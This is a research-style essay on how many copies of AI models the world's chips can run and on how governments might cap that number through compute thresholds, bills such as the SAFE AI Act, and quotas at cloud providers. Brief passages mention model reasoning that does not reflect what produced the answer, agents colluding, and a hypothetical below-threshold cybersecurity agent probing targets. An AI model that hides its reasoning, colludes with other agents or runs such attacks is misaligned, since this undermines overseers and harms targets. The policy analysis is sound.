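The same chips can run 40 times as many copies with short prompts as with long ones. A government estimating how many copies its chips could run would therefore need to know what people were using them for.

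These streams can be converted very roughly into human workers. A stream that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens a day. GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a working day of software tasks, and Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index of model ability. If the two models use similar numbers of tokens, one stream does the work of 0.4 to 4 people. The 170 million streams in the middle row would then do the work of about 65 to 650 million people, but only on software tasks like METR's.

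The figures in the table assume that every Blackwell chip is serving Kimi K2.6, but companies also use chips for training and research, and some chips are idle. On the other hand, the table leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power. It probably also understates how many long-running agents the chips could support, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. Real servers can take most of an agent's history from the cache, as in the AgentX sessions.

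Actual use was much lower than the upper totals. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including the text that models read. If models wrote one token for every eight they read, they would have written about 560 million tokens a second, enough for 16 million streams at 35 tokens a second. A copy cap set at the theoretical maximum for short prompts would therefore not have reduced AI use at the time. Token use must be considerably higher by now, since it was growing about tenfold a year.

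### Measuring agents per chip

Companies and testers have begun to measure the number of copies per chip directly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf, which replays recorded coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at once while keeping up a minimum writing speed and starting each reply within a set time. Testers may use methods that companies use in practice, including reuse of cached text and speculative decoding, but must show that these haven't made the answers less accurate.

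Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports the first results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. A GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at once, while an H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, served 1.4. The GB300 figure is similar to the estimate of 50 streams per chip for Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token prompts (170 million streams on 3.4 million chips). This comparison is only a rough check because the models and test conditions differ.

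The difference between the two chips is smaller per megawatt. NVIDIA says one can run up to 20 times as many agents as the other, and Wccftech reports results of 61,400 agents per megawatt against 2,600. At the higher rate, chips drawing 100 megawatts could run about 6 million agents.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027. It defines an agent as one continuously running session, which is close to a running copy. Li and Bye started from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They converted these shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run, which is far fewer for larger models.

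For today's most capable models, they found that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Working around the clock, these agents would put in as many hours each week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, that is roughly 33 to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

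The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents by a factor of between 11 and 58. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could run a small number of its best agents or many times more agents that each use less compute. The agents that use less compute may need more attempts to finish a task, or may fail at it, so the larger population would not necessarily get more done.

Li and Bye compare agents with people by the hour, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. Their totals also include chips that have yet to be made, and delays in building data centres could keep some of these from being used until after 2027. Not all chips will serve customers either, and in their revenue estimate Li and Bye cautiously assume that only 20% of the computing power will. On that assumption, about 7 to 33 million of the most capable agents would be working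 for paying customers.

### How quickly capacity is growing

The number of copies that chips can support is rising faster than their computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Computing power, measured in 8-bit calculations, grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

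Newer chips account for most of the difference. A standard measure of computing power counts only calculations per second, but an agent also needs memory for its cache, and the chips that share a large model have to exchange data constantly. The index behind the 4.6 figure, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, takes memory and communication between chips into account. A rack of GB300 chips, for example, has 54% more memory than a rack of GB200s.

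In May, Epoch AI had forecast slower growth, with inference capacity for a fixed model and context length rising 3.4-fold a year, in line with the trend in computing power. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, was growing 4.1-fold a year, so Epoch AI thought capacity for long prompts might rise faster for a time.

Sales of new chips show a steadier trend. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023, the factor was about six. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

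This trend describes new sales, which add to the chips already in use. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the chips sold in the latest year will make up about 60% of all the computing power sold to date. Most of the computing power that a copy cap would have to cover is therefore very new.

Growth at this pace would quickly make any fixed limit more restrictive. If governments had capped the number of agents at what the world's chips could support in mid-2025, operators a year later could have used only about 22% of their capacity. A cap on total computing power would have been less restrictive, because newer chips can run more agents with the same number of calculations per second.

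## The case for regulating deployment as well as training

Governments that regulate advanced AI by computing power measure the computation used to train a model, not to run it. They usually set a training-compute threshold, a number of operations above which extra legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which places additional obligations on its developer. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a revenue test to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

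### What a training-compute threshold measures

At six operations per parameter for each token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be just under it.

Regulators set thresholds on training compute because AI systems had gained abilities fairly predictably as developers trained them with more of it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that a threshold let regulators single out a handful of systems and leave most of the industry alone. Developers can also check whether a model crosses the threshold before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities.

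The total computation counted for training stops growing when training ends, however much people use the model afterwards. Inference takes about a third as much computation per token as training, so the model in the example will have used more computation for inference than for training once it has processed 51 trillion tokens. At the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, that would take less than three days. None of this computation counts towards the threshold, so running ten million copies of the model instead of one doesn't change whether the model meets it.

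Ansari compared the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code for advanced AI, and found that all three base their obligations on training compute and none on inference compute. That leaves the number of copies running at once unregulated. Ord argues that omitting inference also makes the thresholds worse at identifying capable models, which was their original purpose.

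### How extra inference can get around a threshold

Training-compute thresholds rest on the assumption that training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. But the same model can do better on a task when it spends more computation on it. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that scores on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning, a form of training through feedback, and also when the finished model spent more computation on each question.

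Extra inference can partly replace training. Ord cites an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much compute in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Since a threshold counts only training compute, someone could use extra inference to make a model below the threshold perform as well as one above it.

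Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. Its training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold, yet it matches a model trained with ten times California's. Most people couldn't afford that much inference for every task, so Ord expects them to use it first on a few important ones. OpenAI's o3 can already use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

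*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a real example. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Neither case isolates the effect of inference, because DeepSeek also trained R1 to reason at length, and better data or training methods can make a model stronger without more training operations.

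Extra inference is one of several ways around a training compute threshold. Ansari cites work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos that lists three others: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model. Those three all involve some training, but extra inference involves none, so counting training operations more carefully would not catch it.

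### Three gaps in oversight

Caparelli Piochi calls the problem that Ord describes "threshold decoupling" and names two further gaps. One is "evaluation staleness", which can arise when a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities with a fixed amount of inference and customers then run it with much more. Smaller models that reason at length can outperform models 14 times their size run at standard settings, so a test at standard settings may badly underestimate what the deployed system can do.

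The other is "reasoning opacity". Some companies hide their models' written reasoning from outside auditors. Experiments have also found that the reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, even when auditors can read it. More inference therefore means more reasoning that nobody outside the company can check.

All three gaps widen when a model works as an agent. Caparelli Piochi imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the training threshold. Tested alone with a normal amount of inference, the model scores below the level considered dangerous. With tools for running code and searching the web, the agent can make hundreds of calls to the model to list a target's weak points, try attacks and look up newly published software flaws.

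The poster also warns that agents can use far more computation for inference than was used in training, though this is true only of many tasks combined. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a task with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, not counting the extra work of processing long contexts. About a million such tasks would use as much computation as training the model did.

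Caparelli Piochi proposes three reforms, which EU officials could add to the technical annexes of the AI Act's code of practice. Developers would declare the most reasoning a customer can request in one call, run their safety tests at that maximum, and, for high-risk uses, keep full records of the model's reasoning for auditors. These rules would give regulators a better idea of what a model can do, but the declared maximum applies to each call, so a company could still make as many calls at once as its chips allowed.

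### How far inference can replace training

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results. The study comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and doesn't necessarily represent the institute's view. MIRI's technical governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

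Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared the best scores in each group at different token budgets. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The study reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. Both factors fit the range Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

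In Ord's example, a model has to make up for three tenfold reductions in training. If offsetting each one takes 14 to 25 times as many tokens, offsetting all three takes about 3,000 to 16,000 times as many. Ord's figure of 10,000 falls inside that range, so the reply supports his exchange rate. The disagreement is over whether the rate holds for three steps in a row.

Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that extra inference usually doesn't make up for less training. In every half-year of model releases, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training also scored higher at any given token budget. Two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a clearer comparison because they differ less in other ways. The larger one had nine times as much training compute and did better at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific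 programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests, so extra inference seems least able to make up for less training when problems are hard.

This weakens Ord's example but doesn't rule it out. On most of the tests, the number of tokens that models can use before they stop improving has grown over time. The study also didn't examine repeated sampling, where an operator runs many attempts and keeps the best. That method works well when a computer can check the answer, as with a program or a mathematical proof. A model with less training is also usually smaller, so each token takes less computing, and the extra computing is less than the extra token count suggests.

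Ord concedes much of this. He accepts that performance plateaus and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of computing to train. He concludes that regulators should adjust thresholds rather than abandon them. One option is to keep the limit of 10²⁶ operations and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models specially trained to use long reasoning. Another is to classify models by how well they perform in tests with plenty of inference. The EU's AI Office could do this because the AI Act lets it designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, but SB 53 gives California no such option.

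A regulator could also add the inference compute used after release to the training total, though Ord's earlier paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns of serious problems with this. Nobody knows on the day of release how much people will use a model, and a weak chatbot could cross the threshold just by becoming popular, even if each conversation needed little compute.

### Inference inside the laboratory

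Ord's other concern is that developers could use inference to train better models, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind started with a network that guessed good moves and had it search through thousands of possible continuations to find stronger ones. It then trained the network to make those stronger moves without searching, and repeated the process. After 40 days the program was rated 5,185 with search. Even without search it was rated 3,055, the level of a professional player.

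Developers might do something similar with language models by having many copies produce long, careful solutions and training the next model on the best ones. Ord notes that this may not work well outside fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla finds this risk harder to dismiss than the risk from extra inference after release, because producing such solutions is quickly getting cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although the estimates varied enormously. Public data can't show whether companies have managed to use their models' solutions to train better models in this way.

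It is also unclear how well the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Ord says inference used in training counts towards the Act's threshold, but the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. Ansari, citing Pistillo, says the Act applies to internal use with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out what this means for inference. If Ord is right, a developer could use millions of copies of an unreleased model to develop its next one before the rules applied to either.

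### Capable models and large numbers

Regulators may want to identify dangerously capable models, or to limit the total work AI does. Only the second goal calls for a copy cap. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon may need one capable copy for a few days, so a national limit of ten million copies would not stop them, though better tests, safeguards and access controls might. A company could also thoroughly test a model of modest ability, find nothing dangerous, and then run enough copies to replace most of a country's call-centre workers.

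One problem can even reduce the other, because extra inference per task leaves fewer chips for other tasks. With 10,000 times as much inference for each task, as in Ord's example, Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would do the work of only 30. Owners could therefore run the fewest copies of the models that most clearly evade a training threshold, at least until inference became cheaper.

The reasons for limiting the number of copies must come from what many copies do together. Ord calls this number a key parameter for AI governance because it determines how much a new model can change the world on its first day. If the copies cost much less than human workers, their owner can spend the profits on more chips and run more copies.

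Running more copies of a model can also make accidents more frequent. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every ten million tasks. A safety test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. If the deployed model performed 1,000 tasks a day, the harm would occur about once in 27 years, but at 100 million tasks a day it would occur about ten times a day.

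The growth in accidents alone is a weak argument for a cap, because useful work grows just as fast. If the work is worth the risk for 1,000 tasks, it is also worth it for 100 million tasks with the same benefit and risk per task. A cap makes more sense if harm grows faster than use, or if hospitals, courts or police can handle only so many incidents at a time.

Goemans and colleagues use the term "diffusion effects" for the combined results of many AI systems working and interacting, which a test of a single model can't predict. One danger they describe is monoculture, where so many organisations depend on the same model that a subtle flaw appears everywhere at once. In financial markets or other closely connected systems, one agent's mistake could set off reactions by others. Agents may also collude, come into conflict or fail to coordinate.

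These are reasons to expect risk to rise with the number of agents, but Goemans and colleagues don't estimate how quickly it rises or at what number it becomes serious. A cap on copies may also be a poor remedy for some of these risks. Ten thousand copies of one model could all fail together, while a million copies spread over several independently built models might not. Goemans and colleagues instead suggest tests with many agents at once, identifiers for individual agents, rules for the organisations that run them, and preparation for the failures that remain. They acknowledge the objection that regulators should concentrate on the base model because it still limits what any system can do. They answer that more people can cause harm as capable models become easier to get, even if the best models stay ahead.

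The possibility that AI copies could do AI research is a stronger reason to limit their number. If even a small part of the AI workforce that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI could do useful AI research, the number of copies would affect how soon more capable models arrived. Those models would have abilities that nobody had tested when the research began.

### What laws and bills require after training

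European rules already deal with inference to some extent. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice, which details how developers of the most advanced models can meet the AI Act's requirements, requires them to account for inference compute when they assess risks. The code also requires developers to monitor models after release. Ansari describes the Act as silent on inference, which is accurate for the threshold but too strong for the duties that apply once a model crosses it. These duties concern what the model could do with more computing and do not limit how much computing all its users may consume.

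Three bills before the US Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main controls on deployment |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Tests by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards |
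| MONITOR Act | Tests by independent organisations, and government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Tests by government evaluators before internal or external use, and binding safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described requirements for independent audits and transparency reports. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version has no Republican co-sponsor so far. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would write into law what Hashim describes as the Trump administration's current approach of approving models before release.

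Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have outlined the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. Such liability might discourage a company from running very large numbers of copies, because each one could add to the damages it owes.

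The powers to approve, block or halt a model place no upper limit on how many copies can run once the government approves it. An emergency order could stop every copy of a dangerous model that the company controls, but it would be a crude way to reduce ten million copies to five million.

One provision of the SAFE AI Act comes closer to a copy cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how quickly companies' AI capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input. If CAISI counted the inference that AI agents use for research, it could limit how many such agents a company ran. The limit presumably wouldn't cover customers' use of finished models, since that isn't an input to development.

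CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim reads as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This requirement could limit the number of copies too, if CAISI set a maximum ratio of agents to people. For example, a company with 2,000 researchers and a limit of 100 agents per researcher could run at most 200,000 research agents. This would tie the number of copies to the company's ability to supervise them, but the company could still run each agent faster.

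Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If the world's capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow about tenfold over those 18 months, so a numerical limit written into the law could be badly out of date by the time it applied.

### Limits on research and limits on copies

The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth are part of a wider debate about "pacing" AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when developers create AI above a given level of ability. They cite an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, that asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled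 what pacing means or how to do it.

A government could succeed at pacing AI, as Lifland and colleagues define it, while the number of running copies kept rising. It would delay the next model, but companies could keep expanding their use of the current one.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record all its chip time, with separate entries for research, internal inference and inference for customers, and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts this share from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the company's computing power then serves customers. Moving chips from research to serving customers could slow the arrival of more capable models, but it would also let customers run more copies of existing ones. That tradeoff might appeal to someone worried about runaway AI research but not to someone worried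 about competition for jobs.

Dean and Larsen's records would still be useful for a copy cap. A regulator could use them to limit total inference as well as the share that goes to research, as long as the company reported its chip time honestly.

In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that researchers had not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. Ansari's September review of twenty inference controls partly fills that gap, but rate limiting, the control most like a cap, applies to each customer separately. If a provider allows every customer 1,000 tokens a second, a million customers can still use a billion tokens a second between them.

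## Limiting copies at the companies that serve models

Most people and businesses use advanced AI models through compute providers, which serve models to customers or rent out the chips to run them. A government could set a national total and require each provider to stay within a share of it. Ansari's review describes several of the tools this would need but does not propose a national total.

### How a quota would work

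In a hypothetical example, a regulator limits the country's providers to a combined 100 million tokens a second from models above a certain level of ability. That is enough for about 2.9 million copies running at 35 tokens a second each, although providers could run fewer copies faster. The regulator divides the total, perhaps by past use or by auction, giving provider A 60 million tokens a second and provider B 40 million. Each provider counts tokens as its servers generate them, and refuses or delays new requests once it reaches its quota.

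The table shows one busy hour, in millions of tokens per second.

| | Provider A | Provider B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Customers' demand | 75 | 30 | 105 |
| Output under fixed quotas | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Output if A can buy B's unused quota | 70 | 30 | 100 |

With fixed quotas, provider A turns customers away while a quarter of provider B's quota goes unused. If the providers can trade quota, the country uses its full allowance and A refuses far fewer requests.

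The regulator would also have to decide over what period to measure output. If it looked only at the daily average, A could generate 75 million tokens a second for twelve hours and 45 million for the other twelve, and still average 60 million. A daily limit would restrict how much work the copies do in a day but not how many run at once, so a cap on copies has to apply by the minute or the second.

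Companies that only rent out chips usually can't see how many tokens their customers' models generate, so the regulator could give them quotas in chip-hours instead. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, A's quota would keep 30,000 chips busy, or 720,000 chip-hours a day. When a company serves its model on rented chips, the regulator would have to make sure that the work counts against only one of the two companies' quotas.

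Auditors would then check the providers' reports. Suppose B reports 30 million tokens a second for the hour, or 108 billion tokens in all. The tokens on its invoices should add up to the same total, and auditors could compare some invoices with customers' own records. They could also read the electricity meter. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, B's reported output takes 15,000 chips and 30 megawatts. A reading of 42 megawatts would leave 12 megawatts unexplained, enough to generate another 12 million tokens a second and put B over its quota. The reading would give auditors a reason to ask for more records, but it wouldn't prove a breach, because B might have used the electricity for training or its chips might have been working inefficiently.

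### What providers already do

Besides counting tokens for billing, providers refuse requests from customers who exceed their limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the company's standard limits as of early December 2026. The table shows those for Claude Opus 5.5, and its last column converts the output limit into a number of running copies, assuming each copy generates 35 tokens a second.

| Customer tier | Requests per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending limit | Approximate running copies |
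|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 400,000 | $500 | 190 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 480 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 | 950 |

For a customer running copies continuously, the spending limit can be more restrictive than the rate limit. Running 190 copies nonstop for 30 days would produce about 17 billion tokens. A Start customer would reach the monthly spending limit before then unless a million tokens cost less than three cents. Larger customers can arrange terms with no monthly spending limit.

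When a customer goes over a rate limit, Anthropic's servers return an error, usually with the time to wait before retrying. The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. The same method could enforce a national quota on how much a provider runs at any moment.

However, these limits have a different purpose from a cap. Anthropic uses them to reduce misuse and manage capacity. OpenAI gives similar reasons, along with fair access for all customers. It automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they buy more credit, so a customer's limit tends to rise with its demand. Each customer has a separate limit, so only the supply of chips limits the total across customers.

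Companies also change the limits at will. In May 2026, Ansari recorded that Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier 4,000. Anthropic has since reorganised its tiers, and the lowest standard one now allows 4,000 requests a minute for its newest models, although some new customers start with less. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that OpenAI had raised the limit for its lowest GPT-5 tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute.

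Both companies also restrict how quickly a customer's use can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Even at that pace, a customer could multiply its use fivefold in an hour.

A regulator would probably need its own counting rules too, because Anthropic's input limits don't count text that the server reads from its cache. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache, and a coding agent that takes 95% from the cache could process 40 million. Leaving out cached text makes sense for managing load, because that text needs much less computing, but it means the models can process more text than the published limits indicate.

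To enforce a quota, a provider would have to add up all its customers' use and compare the total with its share. This looks like a modest extension of what companies do now. Ansari notes that Anthropic already applies a single limit to each customer's requests, whether the customer restricts them to the United States or lets them run anywhere. Giving outsiders good reason to trust the provider's count would be harder.

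### Ansari's ratings

Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms for governing inference into three groups: monitoring, which records what a system does; verification, which checks that the records are true; and enforcement, which restricts the system. Ansari rates the mechanisms using academic research and product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, mostly saved in May 2026.

Each mechanism gets one of four ratings. "Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" mechanisms need roughly two or three more years of work, and those that require research and development need five to ten. "Speculative" mechanisms exist only as ideas. When the evidence was unclear, Ansari chose the less favourable rating. Ansari rated fifteen mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring research and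 development, and one as speculative.

The table lists the mechanisms most relevant to a cap. Its last column gives Ansari's judgement of how well each would work against a state that runs AI models itself.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a state running its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | Deployable | Inadequate |
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | Deployable | Inadequate |
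| Licensing and access control | Deployable | Inadequate |
| Rate limiting | Deployable | Partial |
| Proof from secure hardware of which model ran | Near-term | Partial |
| Measuring energy and cost per request | Speculative | Inadequate |

The "deployable" ratings describe commercial products, not finished systems of regulation. The licensing Ansari describes, for example, is mostly a company deciding which customers may use which of its models. Rate limiting is deployable in the sense that a provider can lower a customer's quota without building anything new.

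The low rating for energy measurement is less of a problem for a cap than it looks. No provider in the review tells customers how much energy each request uses, but auditors checking a national quota could start with a building's total energy use, and data centres already have power meters.

Verification is a larger gap. Some chips have a protected area that can produce cryptographic proof of which program ran inside it. Cloud companies already sell this technology, but none of the four providers includes it in its ordinary service for using models. Even if they did, the proof would show only that the recorded work was genuine. An auditor enforcing a cap also needs to know that no other machines were doing unrecorded work.

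To test the ratings, a second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two, which a cap would not need. Ansari measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari warns against reading much into these figures, since with only seven mechanisms, one changed rating could move them substantially. Only one person rated the other thirteen mechanisms.

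Ansari also rated the mechanisms against twelve kinds of opponent, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developing, deploying, using, or retraining a model. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against the least capable users, but only three were adequate against the most capable. None was adequate against a state-level deployer, and seventeen were rated inadequate. A state can run models on its own servers, where a commercial provider's meters and quotas have no effect.

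Ansari gives rate limiting a partial rating in this case, arguing that even a state would have to go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. The rating seems generous, since a state with enough chips could build its own service. Provider quotas can therefore regulate companies that a government already has authority over, but would do little to restrain a rival government.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

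*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader case for regulating AI through compute providers. Governments often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and those companies have growing incentives to hide unwelcome results. But developers often get their computing from a small number of cloud companies, which already keep records of it. The paper compares cloud companies to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board.

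They proposed four roles for compute providers. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much computing each customer uses. As verifiers, they would check who their customers are and whether customers' reports to the government are accurate. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

A copy cap would mainly use the last three. Suppose an AI company that rents 30,000 chips reports that its models generate 60 million tokens a second. Its cloud provider could confirm the number of chips and check whether they were running models or training them. If the AI company had used up its quota, the cloud provider could refuse to rent it more chips.

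The cloud company could probably do this without reading its customers' data. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic technical measurements are probably enough to tell training from inference and to estimate how much computing a customer has used, although customers might try to disguise their work. Checking finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. A quota raises this problem less severely because the regulator needs only totals.

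Heim and colleagues were concerned with the most advanced AI and with customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and they did not propose limiting the number of copies. Their definition of a compute provider excludes companies that sell access to ready-made models, though they say the same roles could be useful there. Ansari points out that checking customers is harder for inference than for training, because providers handle huge numbers of small, often automated requests instead of a few large contracts. This difficulty matters more for limits on individual customers than for a limit on a provider's total.

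### Customer identification since 2024

Heim and colleagues wrote as the US government was preparing identity checks for cloud customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and to parts of President Biden's now-revoked AI order. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a March 2025 copy of the proposal, lists it as not enacted.

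The government has since turned to export controls on chips instead. For years these controls did not cover rented computing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the controls this way.

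According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

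Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In the Artificial Analysis tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s, served 1.4 coding agents each. A data centre using H200s could therefore run about 1,060 agents for these customers before the licence requirement applied, and one using newer chips could run many more.

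The rule resembles a provider quota in some ways. It measures the computing power a data centre makes available to customers, whether they use it for training or inference. It also adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over linked sites. But it doesn't cap copies, because a data centre can exceed the threshold with a licence and customers from most countries don't count towards it. Operators will need to know who owns their customers, though the rule is not a general identification law. The rule also removed an earlier export classification for AI model weights, which leaves the government relying more on controlling the hardware than the weights.

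### Split accounts, resale and foreign providers

A customer couldn't get around a provider's quota by opening several accounts, because provider A would count every token towards its 60 million, whichever account requested it. Extra accounts would help only if the regulator also limited individual customers, for instance to stop one firm from running a million agents. Providers would then have to work out which accounts belong to the same customer. They already verify accounts and keep logs, but Ansari notes that this falls short of a full identity check. A firm could also divide its work between A and B, and only a regulator with both companies' records could add up the total.

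Resellers buy access in bulk and sell it to people the provider never deals with. If they resell tokens, the provider's token count is still correct. If they resell rented chips, there may be nobody counting the tokens, but the provider knows how many chips it has rented out, and the regulator can count those chip-hours towards the provider's quota. Enforcing limits on individual customers would require resellers to identify their buyers. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to do this.

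Selling a model through another company can help auditors by creating a second set of records. Ansari reports that Google keeps 60 days of logged requests and replies for certain advanced models on its cloud, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's own policy.

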